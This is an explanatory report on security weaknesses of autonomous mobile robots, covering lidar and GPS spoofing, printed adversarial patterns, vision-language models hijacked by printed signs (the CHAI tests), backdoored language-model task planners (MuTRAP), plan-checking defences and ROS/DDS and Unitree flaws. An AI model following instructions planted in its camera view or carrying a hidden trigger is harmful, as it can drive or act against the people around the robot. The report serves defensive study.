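If a robot stops whenever any one of its sensors reports an obstacle, adding a sensor gives an attacker another way to stop it. But the added sensor also makes a collision harder to cause, because the attacker must hide the obstacle from every sensor that covers that spot.

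For position, the effect of a false signal depends on what the software does when sensors disagree. In the earlier example, the lidar indicates a movement of 0.14 m and the wheels indicate none. If the software averages the two and gives the lidar nine times as much weight, the result is still wrong by 0.13 m. If it instead uses the wheels as a check and rejects the lidar whenever the two differ by more than 0.05 m, the error disappears. This difference between averaging and checking may explain why FAST-LIO2 and GLIM failed in the *D-SLAMSpoof* tests despite their inertial data, while a defence using the same kind of data worked in simulation.

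A patient attacker can try to stay within the tolerance. A lidar error that grows by 0.04 m per scan would pass the check but still grow by 0.4 m a second. The software can counter this by comparing totals over several seconds, since the gap keeps widening. But wheels slip and inertial readings drift, so the software must also tolerate some disagreement over longer periods.

Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection*, exploited that tolerance by using an additional inertial sensor to estimate the target vehicle's motion and adjusting the false GPS positions to fit. In their experiments, the vehicle's own inertial check did not detect the false positions. This attack is much more demanding than freezing the reported position while the vehicle drives on, but a frozen position would immediately conflict with the wheel measurements.

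Evidence on both sides is limited. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against sensor fusion. In Khan and colleagues' sample, 41 of 48 studies altered the input to the sensors and only 6 targeted fusion itself. Many published success rates therefore describe robots with less protection than a typical commercial model. Xiao and colleagues conclude that fusion cannot completely defend against false signals. That seems right, but an imperfect check can still make an attack much harder. On balance, extra sensors protect a robot's position estimate well if the software rejects readings that disagree implausibly with the others, but poorly if it only averages them.

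### What the attacker needs

None of these attacks can be carried out over the internet. The table shows what each requires, with price ranges from Xu and colleagues (2022) where they apply.

| False signal | Equipment | Distance | Machine tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses at a lidar | Laser, lens and tracking device; over $1,000 | Up to 50 m | Ground vehicle |
| Mirror beside a lidar's route | Full-length mirror | About 3 m or less | Electric wheelchair |
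| Sound at an inertial sensor | Sound source; $100 to $1,000 | Usually close | Headset |
| False satellite signals | Pen-sized radio; about $220 | About 40 m | Road vehicle |
| Projected light at a depth camera | Light sources; under $1,000 | 7 m | Flying drone |

Laser attacks need a clear line of sight because the beam must hit the lidar. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) considers them hard to sustain against a moving machine, since the attacker must keep the beam precisely aimed and in time with the scan. Nagata and colleagues addressed the aiming problem with a camera to find the lidar and a motorized turntable to follow it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* instead studies malicious software hidden inside the lidar, which an attacker could trigger with a light signal. This removes the need for continuous aiming, but someone must first get the software into the sensor.

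Knowing the robot's route matters as much as having the equipment. All three lidar studies assume that the attacker knows the route in advance, and in *SLAMSpoof* the attacker also maps it beforehand. This is reasonable for a hospital robot that uses the same corridor every hour. It is less reasonable for a warehouse robot whose route changes with each order, although even that robot probably returns to the same charging point. The laser studies also assume that the attacker knows the lidar model, which is often recognizable by sight, but not that the attacker has access to the robot's software.

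The mirror attack also has practical difficulties. Its effect shrinks quickly as the mirror moves away from the route, and the researchers had to swing the mirror by hand outdoors because the wind disturbed their motor. Wind would not be a problem indoors, but a stranger swinging a full-length mirror in a hospital corridor would attract attention.

### Few tests on indoor robots

Most of this evidence comes from cars, drones and test rigs. The indoor *D-SLAMSpoof* trial is the closest to a warehouse or hospital robot, but it used a sensor rig and evaluated position estimates from recordings, so it did not show a working robot driving off course.

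Older experiments on indoor robots used simpler interference. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) blocked part of a lidar's view or made all its distances read zero. Comparing the readings with the robot's possible movements detected both faults within about half a second, but they were crude, and a carefully moved false wall is a harder test. *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation* (2020) made a real cleaning robot act on false distance readings by entering through its Wi-Fi and changing the numbers in software. This shows what false readings can do to a robot, but not that a physical signal could produce them.

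Published spoofing tests on safety scanners seem to be rarer still, and none of the experiments above used one. A safety scanner is a certified laser sensor that signals the safety controller when something is too close. It measures distance with reflected light, so it has the same basic weakness as any lidar, but its certified fault checks may respond differently to a false pulse. If a scanner stops the robot whenever its readings look wrong, many attacks would only interrupt the robot's work. An attack that hides a real obstacle from the scanner would be dangerous, and without tests nobody can say how well a given model resists it.

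*Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) lists the sensors of eight commercial robot ranges. For MiR's robots, it lists two laser safety scanners, depth cameras and proximity sensors, but no separate navigation lidar. The safety scanners are probably used for navigation too, in which case one false signal could affect both the planned route and the emergency stop.

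## What new ways in does machine learning open?

A learned model can fail even when every sensor reading is accurate, because nobody wrote the rules it uses to interpret them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match a set of examples. An attacker can show the model an image that it misjudges, put written instructions in view of its camera, or tamper with the training data or the model file before the robot starts work. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the common terms "evasion" for attacks on a model's input at run time and "poisoning" for attacks on its training data.

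### How small changes add up

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered so that a learned model misjudges it. A very simple model shows why images are vulnerable. Suppose it receives 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness *xᵢ* between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight *wᵢ*, which is either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results:

score = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

If the score is above zero, the robot detects a person in the image. An attacker who wants to hide the person darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the robot no longer detects the person. A human would probably see no difference between the two images.

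Suppose the model uses a single range reading with a weight of 1. Changing that reading by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.01. To move it by 1.0, the attacker would need a change 100 times as large, which a simple plausibility check is more likely to catch.

Random noise does much less harm than a deliberate change of the same size. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A model can therefore perform well on grainy images and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

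Real models are much more complicated than this sum, but anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score for a given image, change the pixels slightly and repeat. An attacker without a copy can do the same with a similar model and hope that the altered image also works on the target.

An attacker standing in a corridor cannot adjust every pixel in a robot's camera image, but can use a printed pattern to change a few pixels by a large amount. In the example, a pattern that covers 200 pixels (2% of the image) and changes each by 0.5 moves the score by 200 × 0.01 × 0.5, which is again 1.0. In simulations of robot arms controlled by a learned model, *VLAGuard* (2026) found that the arms failed 70% to 80% of their tasks once a pattern covered 2% of the view. A pattern therefore does not have to fill the image, although the match with the example's 2% is a coincidence.

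### Printed patterns on real machines

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a pattern printed on a sheet of A4 paper. A pedestrian wore it on their chest while a car approached from 20 m away at about 7 km/h. With a blank sheet, the detector's confidence score for the pedestrian stayed above 0.9. With the pattern, the detector missed the pedestrian completely. However, the detector analysed video from a phone inside the car and did not control the brakes.

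A model's mistake does not always make the vehicle fail, as Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues stress. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks used patterns meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor replication probably does not explain the gap, since the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the research models.

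Wang and colleagues found a likely explanation in the cars' software, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has driven past it. A pattern meant to hide a sign must therefore work every time the car could detect the sign, while a pattern meant to create a false sign has to work only once.

The same reasoning applies to a robot that remembers where it last saw a person. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested printed patterns against detectors for fixed cameras. Its own pattern reduced the detection rate from 100% to 9% for a person standing still and to 36% for a person walking. If successive images were independent, the detector would miss the standing person in ten images in a row about 40% of the time, but the walking person only about 1% of the time. Successive images resemble one another, so the real chance of missing a walking person is probably higher. With independent images, a pattern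 that created a false obstacle in 10% of them would succeed at least once in ten images about 65% of the time. An attacker can therefore make such a robot stop for no reason more easily than make it drive into someone.

Some commercial machines are easier to deceive. *FlyTrap* (2025) used a printed umbrella against consumer drones that follow a person by camera. The drone's software draws a box around the person in the image, and the drone moves to keep the box the same size. The umbrella's pattern made the box shrink to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone flew closer, as it would if the person had moved away. Halving the size of the box roughly halves the drone's distance from the person.

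In ten flights each, a HoverAir drone crashed eight times, a DJI Neo crashed six times, and the more advanced DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed. In six of its flights, though, the Mini 4 Pro started 12 m from the attacker and came within 9 m. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones, whose software the researchers had not seen. A wheeled robot that follows a nurse by camera could make the same mistake if it also judges distance from the size of the box.

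Robot arms have failed more consistently. Many of the recent tests involve a vision-language-action model, a learned model that turns camera images and natural-language instructions into robot movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed 18 cm square in an arm's workspace cut its success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a pattern reduced another arm's successes at putting a toy duck in a bowl from 19 out of 20 to 5 out of 20.

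These arms worked at tables under fixed cameras, with the pattern always in view, whereas a mobile robot might pass a poster in seconds. There is less evidence on navigation. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) put patterns on objects that robots had to find by camera and reduced their success rate by 22% on average, but only in simulation. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studied altered images that mislead a robot about where it is. Using a learned model to recognize places therefore makes localization vulnerable to such images too.

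### Distance, angle and light

At twice the distance, a pattern covers a quarter as many pixels and its fine detail blurs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested patterns worn by people and got its best results at 1 to 1.5 m with the person facing the camera. Results were weaker at 30° to either side. The attack in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) succeeded almost 80% of the time against a traffic-sign model when the attacker had a copy of the model. Its success rate fell with distance but was similar across the angles tested.

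Large or repeated patterns can work over a wider range of distances and angles. The *FlyTrap* umbrella worked well in video taken from up to about 20 m away. For learned models that estimate depth from two cameras, *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) compared a pattern adjusted pixel by pixel with one built from a repeated texture. Only the repeated texture still worked when the researchers turned the patterns by 45°.

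The effect of light is less predictable. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026), one pattern reduced a number-plate detector's confidence by 20.5% on average and by 31.2% in full sun. But a second pattern, designed to make the software read a different number, worked best at dusk, when it succeeded only 17.8% of the time. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that patterns generally became less effective with distance, but with large, irregular exceptions that it attributed partly to lighting and the camera.

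An altered object can do more harm when it is visible to more of a robot's cameras. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an object visible to one camera reduced the robot's success rate by 14% to 19%, while one visible to three cameras reduced it by 31% to 40%. So extra cameras do not necessarily protect a robot if a single model combines all their images.

### Defences against printed patterns

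The best defence against collisions on most mobile robots is the lidar they already carry. A pattern that hides a person from a camera model does not change how far away the person is, so the lidar still marks an obstacle in the costmap. The robot may pass closer than it should because it does not recognize the obstacle as a person, but it should not drive into them.

Lidar cannot replace a camera when colour or meaning matters. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) attacked traffic-light detection models by placing printed patterns below the lights. They tested the patterns on a mobile traffic light in a laboratory and on permanent lights in a test area. Their experiments included attacks that make a model classify a red light as green. A delivery robot that crosses roads needs a second source for the signal, such as a radio message from the traffic light, or a rule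 that it also checks for approaching cars.

Developers can make the model itself harder to deceive through adversarial training, which includes adversarial inputs in the training data. *PBCAT* (2025) adapts this method to physical attacks on object detectors. The main drawback is the extra computing time. If creating each altered image takes ten calculations, training on that image takes about eleven instead of one. Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary images, and its benefit may not last. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), one printed outfit defeated several defences in physical tests.

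Software can also check whether an object's behaviour makes sense over time. On recorded video, *FlyTrap* tested a check called PercepGuard, which raised an alarm in 60.7% of attacks and almost never during normal tracking. A pattern redesigned to evade it cut the alarm rate to 2.8%. Another check, VOGUES, still caught 52.4% of the redesigned attacks, but it also raised an alarm for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, which would make it hard for a drone to follow someone carrying one.

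A robot has to run its defence many times a second on the same small computer as the rest of its software. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) therefore rates defences on speed and computing needs, as well as on how well they handle new attacks and explain their decisions.

For robot arms, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* compares the arm's apparent position in the camera image with its joint readings. The principle is the same as checking a lidar against the wheels, since a printed pattern can change the camera model's estimate of the arm's position but not the joint readings. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that the mechanics of real arms also smooth their movements, which partly compensates for a model's wrong decisions.

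### Signs that a robot treats as orders

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and answers in words. It converts both inputs into numbers in the same internal format, and a single language model processes them together. Nothing in that format reliably distinguishes the owner's instruction from the words on a sign in the image. Because the model was trained to follow written instructions, it may follow the sign. Vision-language-action models, which output movements instead of words, can have the same weakness.

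An ordinary sign detector does not have this problem because it can only output the kinds of sign in its training data. It can still mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), tested the weakness on a small robotic car. They parked a second vehicle in front of it, so the correct decision was to stop. Then they put up a printed sign telling the car to go ahead, either on the parked vehicle or beside the route. The table shows how often each model decided to proceed:

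| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked vehicle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's written explanation for one decision mentioned the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to think moving was safe. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher failure rate to its better reading ability. If they are right, improving a model's reading could make this attack easier.

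The percentages are based on the models' answers to photographs taken in varying light and positions, not on actual collisions. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. The attackers could also test signs on the model in advance and knew the general instructions the robot's designers had given the model.

In simulation, signs misled GPT-4o in 73% of trials when it chose a landing site for a drone, 82% when it drove a car and 92% when it looked for a particular police car. The last figure comes from the paper's results, but its introduction gives 95.5%. The wording of the signs mattered most, but appearance mattered too. On the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded only 25.5% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand the instructions meant for the robot.

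In 2026 the security company VicOne demonstrated an attack on a robot dog at CYBERSEC, a conference in Taiwan. It had trained the dog's vision-language-action model to raise its fists at a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape at a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher held a flyer with prominent words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. This is much weaker evidence than *CHAI*, because VicOne sells robot security and chose both the training and the flyer, and the article doesn't give the number of trials. The demonstration shows that the attack can affect a legged robot's movements, but not how often it would work on a product.

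Tests on navigation are again limited. According to *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, the PINA attack, which inserts instructions into the input of navigation software, has been tested only in simulation. Spoken or typed requests can also make language-driven robots break their own rules.

Limiting what the model can decide is a better defence than erasing all text from the camera images, which would leave the robot unable to read room numbers or a notice about a wet floor. The model might describe the scene or suggest a route, while programmed software accepts destinations only from the fleet server and the safety controller stops the robot for obstacles. In the *CHAI* test, the parked vehicle was solid, so a working safety scanner should have prevented a collision whatever the sign said. However, a robot with a fixed list of actions loses some of the ability to handle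 unexpected situations that made a language model attractive.

### Backdoors in training data

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built backdoors into language models that plan tasks for household robots. They presented the work at IROS 2026, a major robotics conference (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*).

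The attack does not require access to the large language model itself. Robot developers often leave such a model unchanged on a central server and train a small set of extra numbers, called a soft prompt, that adapts it to their robot. In the study, the attacker either supplied the data for this training or carried it out. In most of the experiments, about one training example in ten contained a trigger and a harmful plan (a poisoning ratio of 0.1). The training rewarded correct plans for ordinary requests and harmful plans for requests with a trigger.

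Across seven language models, the triggers produced the complete harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the models avoided harmful plans in at least 99.4% of cases. Five of the models also performed ordinary tasks in a simulated home, and their average success rate was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it. An owner who tested such a robot only on its normal work would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

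The team then used a real robot, a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, with a toy knife, a toy hand and toy fruit in front of it. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the robot picked up the knife and made a cutting movement on the hand. The demonstration was not a measured series of trials, but it shows that a robot arm can carry out a harmful plan from the language model.

The attacker must both poison the training and get the trigger word into a request. The second step may be easy if the robot takes spoken orders from the public, but much harder if only the fleet server can give it tasks.

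Owners could search a model for triggers before using it, but existing methods mostly look for one dominant trigger. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that these methods work less well when a model has several. In their tests with 20 triggers, even the least reliable trigger worked 98.1% of the time.

### Checking a plan before the robot carries it out

The same group also developed a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), in which a second, trusted language model checks each plan for harm instead of looking for triggers. They tested it on ordinary household plans and on copies with harmful actions added. In one example, they hid a step in a plan for serving coffee that had the robot throw away a box with medicine still in it.

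The simplest version reads the whole plan at once. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, 96% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 86% of the harmful plans. Weaker models did much worse, and Phi-4 caught only 51%. A more thorough version checks the plan step by step and updates a description of the room after each action. This helped the weaker models, but with GPT-OSS-120B only 75% of the alarms were correct, and it caught about the same share of harmful plans as before. The model had started flagging harmless actions, such as walking towards a rubbish bin.

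The drawbacks are therefore false alarms and delay. Nearly all plans in daily use are harmless, so a larger share of alarms would be false than in a test set with many harmful plans. The step-by-step version also needs two responses from a language model for each action, or 40 for a plan with 20 steps, where the simpler version needs one. A delivery robot could wait a few seconds before it sets off, but not while it is avoiding a person.

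A plan checker could also catch some orders that come from signs. It would need an independent description of the room, because a camera model misled by a sign could give it a false one.

### Model files that run code

Robot developers often start with a model that somebody else trained and shared online. Its weights may contain a backdoor, and the file may contain a malicious program. For years, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, saved models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file can include instructions that the computer carries out while loading it, so an attack can begin before the model processes any images. These instructions run with the privileges of the program that opened the file. If that program has root access, the attacker can control the robot's whole computer.

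The best defence against malicious code in model files is a format that stores only numbers and their arrangement, such as safetensors. Recent versions of PyTorch also block arbitrary code from running when a model file is loaded, by default. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, because developers have to convert older models and may have to rewrite unusual ones. Robots with old software may lack the newer protection.

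A backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so a safer file format does not remove it. A digital signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the training data were clean. A company can reduce the risk of a backdoor by collecting its own data and training its own model, but this costs much more. Even then, a tampered software update could replace the model.

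### Robots without learned models

Not every robot is open to these attacks. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, distinguishes preprogrammed and remotely operated robots from those that learn to interpret their surroundings. A mobile robot can plan its own route without a learned model, using lidar, a stored map and programmed software. The table shows which attacks can affect each kind of robot.

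| Robot | Adversarial patterns | Written signs as orders | Poisoned training or model files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided vehicle that follows tape | No | No | No |
| Lidar robot with programmed planning | No | No | No |
| Lidar robot with a learned person detector | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot under the control of a vision-language-action model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker can still feed false lidar points to a robot without learned models, and its network connections are just as exposed. The robot also cannot tell a patient from a laundry cart or understand a spoken request. The owner of a robot that moves pallets between fixed stations may not need either ability.

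## What do wireless links and robot middleware expose?

Every autonomous robot, with or without a learned model, depends on messages that its programs exchange many times a second. Most robots also send and receive some messages by radio. An attacker who can add a speed command to these messages does not need to deceive a sensor or a model, because the motors act on whatever speed the command contains.

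### One speed, two senders

To make the hospital robot drive straight ahead at 0.5 m/s, its planning software publishes that speed on a topic. The program that runs the motors subscribes to the topic and turns the wheels to match the speed in the latest message. Neither program needs to identify the other.

Without authentication, the motor program cannot distinguish the planner from any other sender. If a visitor's laptop joins the network and publishes a speed of zero on the same topic, the motor program accepts that too. The intruder does not have to silence the planner. If the planner publishes 20 times a second and the intruder 100 times, each genuine command lasts about 5 ms on average before a false one replaces it. The planner then controls the wheels for about 100 ms of each second (20 × 5 ms), and the robot's average speed falls from 0.5 m/s to about 0.05 m/s.

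Other topics are just as open. An intruder could subscribe to the camera images, or publish false lidar scans, which would have the same effect as spoofing the lidar but require no laser. A separate safety controller should still stop the robot in front of a person if it reads its own scanner directly.

### ROS and the closed network

The original ROS relied on a closed network to keep unauthorized users out. A central program called the master keeps a list of topics and their publishers. A program that needs camera images gets the publisher's address from the master, then connects to the publisher directly. The master accepts requests from any program that can reach it. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) reports that the designers deliberately left security out because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. That choice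 was defensible for a research tool as long as the laboratory's network was closed.

Between December 2017 and January 2018, DeMarinis and colleagues searched the public internet three times for ROS masters, covering about 3.7 billion addresses each time. They found 144, 122 and 102, more than 70% of them on university or research networks. In each search, between 12 and 19 appeared to belong to real robots, with both sensors and moving parts. Most of the others belonged to simulations or standalone sensors, or had nothing else running.

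These figures are approximate because the researchers looked only at topic names and did not connect to strangers' robots. Two of the robots they found were their own, a drone and a two-armed Baxter, which they had not meant to put online. With permission from a research group at an American university, they also viewed images from the camera on that group's robot and moved the robot over the internet.

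Finding exposed robots takes little effort. *Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (2018) describes a second search from the same period that scanned the whole internet in less than five minutes. About six years after the first searches, another series of searches found an average of more than 190 exposed ROS hosts, an increase of nearly 60%. Cleaning robots probably explain much of the rise, since the count without them is closer to the earlier one.

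The early searches were for ROS masters, which ROS 2 does not have, so they provide no information about ROS 2 robots. Even so, 190 hosts is far fewer than the 68,243 industrial devices that Rodda and Mavroudis found online. For most robots, an intruder is more likely to be someone who has already reached the local network.

### A test of a divided network

The standard way to contain such an intruder is segmentation, dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020), in *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, tested how well this protects ROS. They built a model assembly line with six robot arms from Universal Robots and divided its network into five levels, following NIST's guide and an international standard. They also hardened some of the computers. They then ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers acted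 as attackers trying to gain control of the ROS network.

All four groups of attacks compromised the network, and three of them took control of most of the robots. One started from a developer's computer on the office side. A flaw in a common ROS package let the attackers take over the central control station, which ran the ROS master. The firewalls had to let this station communicate with the others, so they also let the attackers through. Other attacks relied on ROS's lack of authentication. In one, the attackers placed their own computer between two machines and could alter the messages between them.

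Some of the robots withstood the attacks, and the researchers were optimistic that companies could eventually secure ROS, but their conclusion at the time was unfavourable. The exercise ran largely in simulation and assumed the attackers already had a foothold inside the company. Two of the five researchers worked for the security company Alias Robotics. None of this undermines the main finding that a firewall cannot block false commands from a computer that is supposed to send commands, because that finding follows from the design.

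### What DDS Security adds

Open Robotics, which maintains ROS, proposed a successor, ROS 2, in 2014. ROS 2 replaced the master with DDS, which has its own security standard. ROS 2 uses three parts of that standard through a set of tools called SROS2.

Authentication verifies each program's identity. The robot's owner signs a certificate for each program, linking its name to a cryptographic key, and two programs check each other's certificates before they exchange messages. Access control limits what an authenticated program may do. A signed permission file lists the topics it may publish to and those it may subscribe to, while a second file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether unknown programs can join. Encryption makes messages unreadable to outsiders and lets recipients detect tampering.

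On the hospital robot, these measures would stop the visitor's laptop, which has no certificate. They would also restrict a program that shows camera images on a nurse's tablet. The program has a certificate, but its permission file does not list the speed topic, so DDS rejects any speed it tries to publish. The measures would not help if an attacker took over the planner, because the planner has permission to set the speed.

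### Why many teams leave it off

ROS 2 sends its messages unencrypted until somebody configures SROS2, which takes work. A robot with 30 programs and 50 topics has 30 × 50 × 2 = 3,000 possible permissions to publish or subscribe. The owner can deny most of them at once, but must find and grant each one the robot needs and update the permission files whenever a developer adds a topic. A missing permission looks like an ordinary fault because the message fails to arrive, and the quickest fix is to turn security off.

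*The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), a survey, describes how cryptographic work competes with time-sensitive tasks for processor time, and proposes moving authentication to dedicated hardware. It also cites software that generates permission files automatically, which avoids the mistakes people make when writing them by hand and makes permission checks faster.

In a survey of the ROS community, 73% of participants thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots. The same share said their organizations were willing to invest, but only 26% had done so. People who answer a security survey probably care about security more than most, so the share of the whole community that has invested may be lower.

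Some older robots run ROS and ROS 2 programs side by side and connect them with a software bridge. ROS has no security of its own, so an intruder on the ROS side can use the bridge to reach the ROS 2 programs, even if the owner has configured ROS 2's protection.

### Flaws in Secure ROS 2

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues examined a system with SROS2 configured correctly. They assumed that an attacker controlled one robot in a group working together. From more than 500,000 lines of ROS 2 code, they identified the 23 functions that matter most for communication and built a formal model of them. They then used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible states, to look for violations of six security requirements.

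Researchers found four flaws in SROS2 and DDS. Two could let a hostile robot keep access that the owner had withdrawn. When the owner issued a new permission file, SROS2 did not cancel the old one, which still carried a valid signature. DDS also loaded permissions only when a program started. The other two flaws leaked information. By default, SROS2 signed some messages without encrypting them, which revealed who was communicating with whom, and the official sample projects put details of other programs into each robot's permission file.

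Deng and colleagues confirmed the flaws in simulation and on real robots, using four sets of software from Open Robotics and Amazon. A single hostile robot could shut down the whole system, make other robots crash, or steal users' private information. The ROS 2 maintainers acknowledged the findings and added instructions for cancelling certificates by hand, but no automatic method existed yet when the paper came out.

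The method was designed to report only real flaws, not to find all of them. Deng and colleagues came across another weakness by hand. Even when messages are encrypted, their timing and length can reveal which robots receive the same topic.

All four flaws require an attacker who already controls a robot with a valid certificate. They make it important to replace certificates promptly after a break-in, but they are a poor reason to leave SROS2 off.

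### Zenoh

Zenoh is a newer protocol that ROS 2 can use instead of DDS. It is designed to reduce delay and the extra data sent with each message. According to *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* (2024), it supports plug-ins for authentication and can run over TLS, the encryption that protects websites.

Zenoh differs mainly in letting the owner secure chosen boundaries instead of all traffic, an approach that *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* calls boundary security. For example, a hospital might encrypt messages between the robot and the fleet server but not those between the lidar and the planner inside the robot, so the robot uses no computing time to encrypt its lidar scans.

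This is a sensible compromise if the boundary is in the right place. However, an intruder who gets past the boundary finds unprotected programs behind it, the same weakness that Rodda and Mavroudis described in factories. The owner also still has to turn the protection on. Zenoh reduces the overhead of security, which removes one reason to leave it off, but a team that never configures it is no safer than with DDS.

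### Why Bluetooth set-up is a weak moment

Middleware matters to an attacker who has reached the robot's network. The attacker may gain that access by radio, and the robot is often most vulnerable when someone first switches it on.

A new robot usually has no keyboard and lacks its owner's Wi-Fi password, so a phone app commonly sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. The robot has no record of its owner yet, so it must accept instructions from an unknown phone. It also cannot verify the phone through the manufacturer's server, because it is not online.

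Manufacturers can require proof that the person setting up the robot is standing next to it, for example by having them press a button or enter a code printed under a cover. They can also give each robot its own key and close the set-up connection after a few minutes. For a robot that is in use for five years, a five-minute limit cuts the time the connection is open to attack from about 2.6 million minutes to five.

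The robot must also handle the network details safely. If its software passes a network name to the operating system in an unsafe form, part of that text may run as a command. This flaw is called command injection.

### Unitree's robots

The best-documented cases come from Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and humanoids. Like these walking robots, wheeled robots use Bluetooth set-up and DDS. The table lists four disclosures in order. "EDU" is Unitree's label for versions sold for research and teaching.

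| Disclosed | Models | Where the attacker must be | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Go2 and B2 dogs; G1 and H1 humanoids | In Bluetooth range | Mostly complete by 29 September 2025, according to Unitree |
| February 2026 | Go2, firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.9; EDU version also 1.1.11 | On the robot's network | Firmware 1.1.13, but probably not for the EDU version |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 | In Bluetooth range | Cloud service fixed in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack |
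| October 2026 | Go2, firmware 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 | On a network that reaches the robot | Firmware 1.1.11.5, according to AI-generated advice |

*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (IEEE Spectrum, 2025) describes a Bluetooth flaw found by the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre. The robots encrypted their Bluetooth set-up messages with fixed keys that were already public, so anyone nearby could pose as the owner and use command injection to get root access. The flaw affected four models because they share firmware, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

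An infected robot could also search for others in range and infect them without human help. Malicious software that spreads this way is called a worm. Makris and Finisterre published only a harmless demonstration that restarted the robot. They had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July and announced fixes only after the researchers went public.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who led the red-team exercise and founded Alias Robotics, advised owners to keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. He added that an owner would have to hack the robot to secure it properly.

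The February 2026 flaw shows that an open topic can carry more than a false speed. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and a colleague found that the Go2 accepted DDS messages without authentication. Some topics led to a service that runs programs written by the robot's users, so anyone on the robot's network could make it run their own code with root access. The code could remain on the robot for later use.

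Unitree responded much better this time. Its security team replied within a day, reproduced the flaw and opened an official reporting programme in November 2025. Newer standard firmware already hid the topics, but the EDU version still exposed them. Laflamme expected this to continue because researchers buy that version to program the robot themselves. The open access that helps an attacker is therefore part of the product. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded a weakness in how Unitree protected firmware updates, apparently on all its current models.

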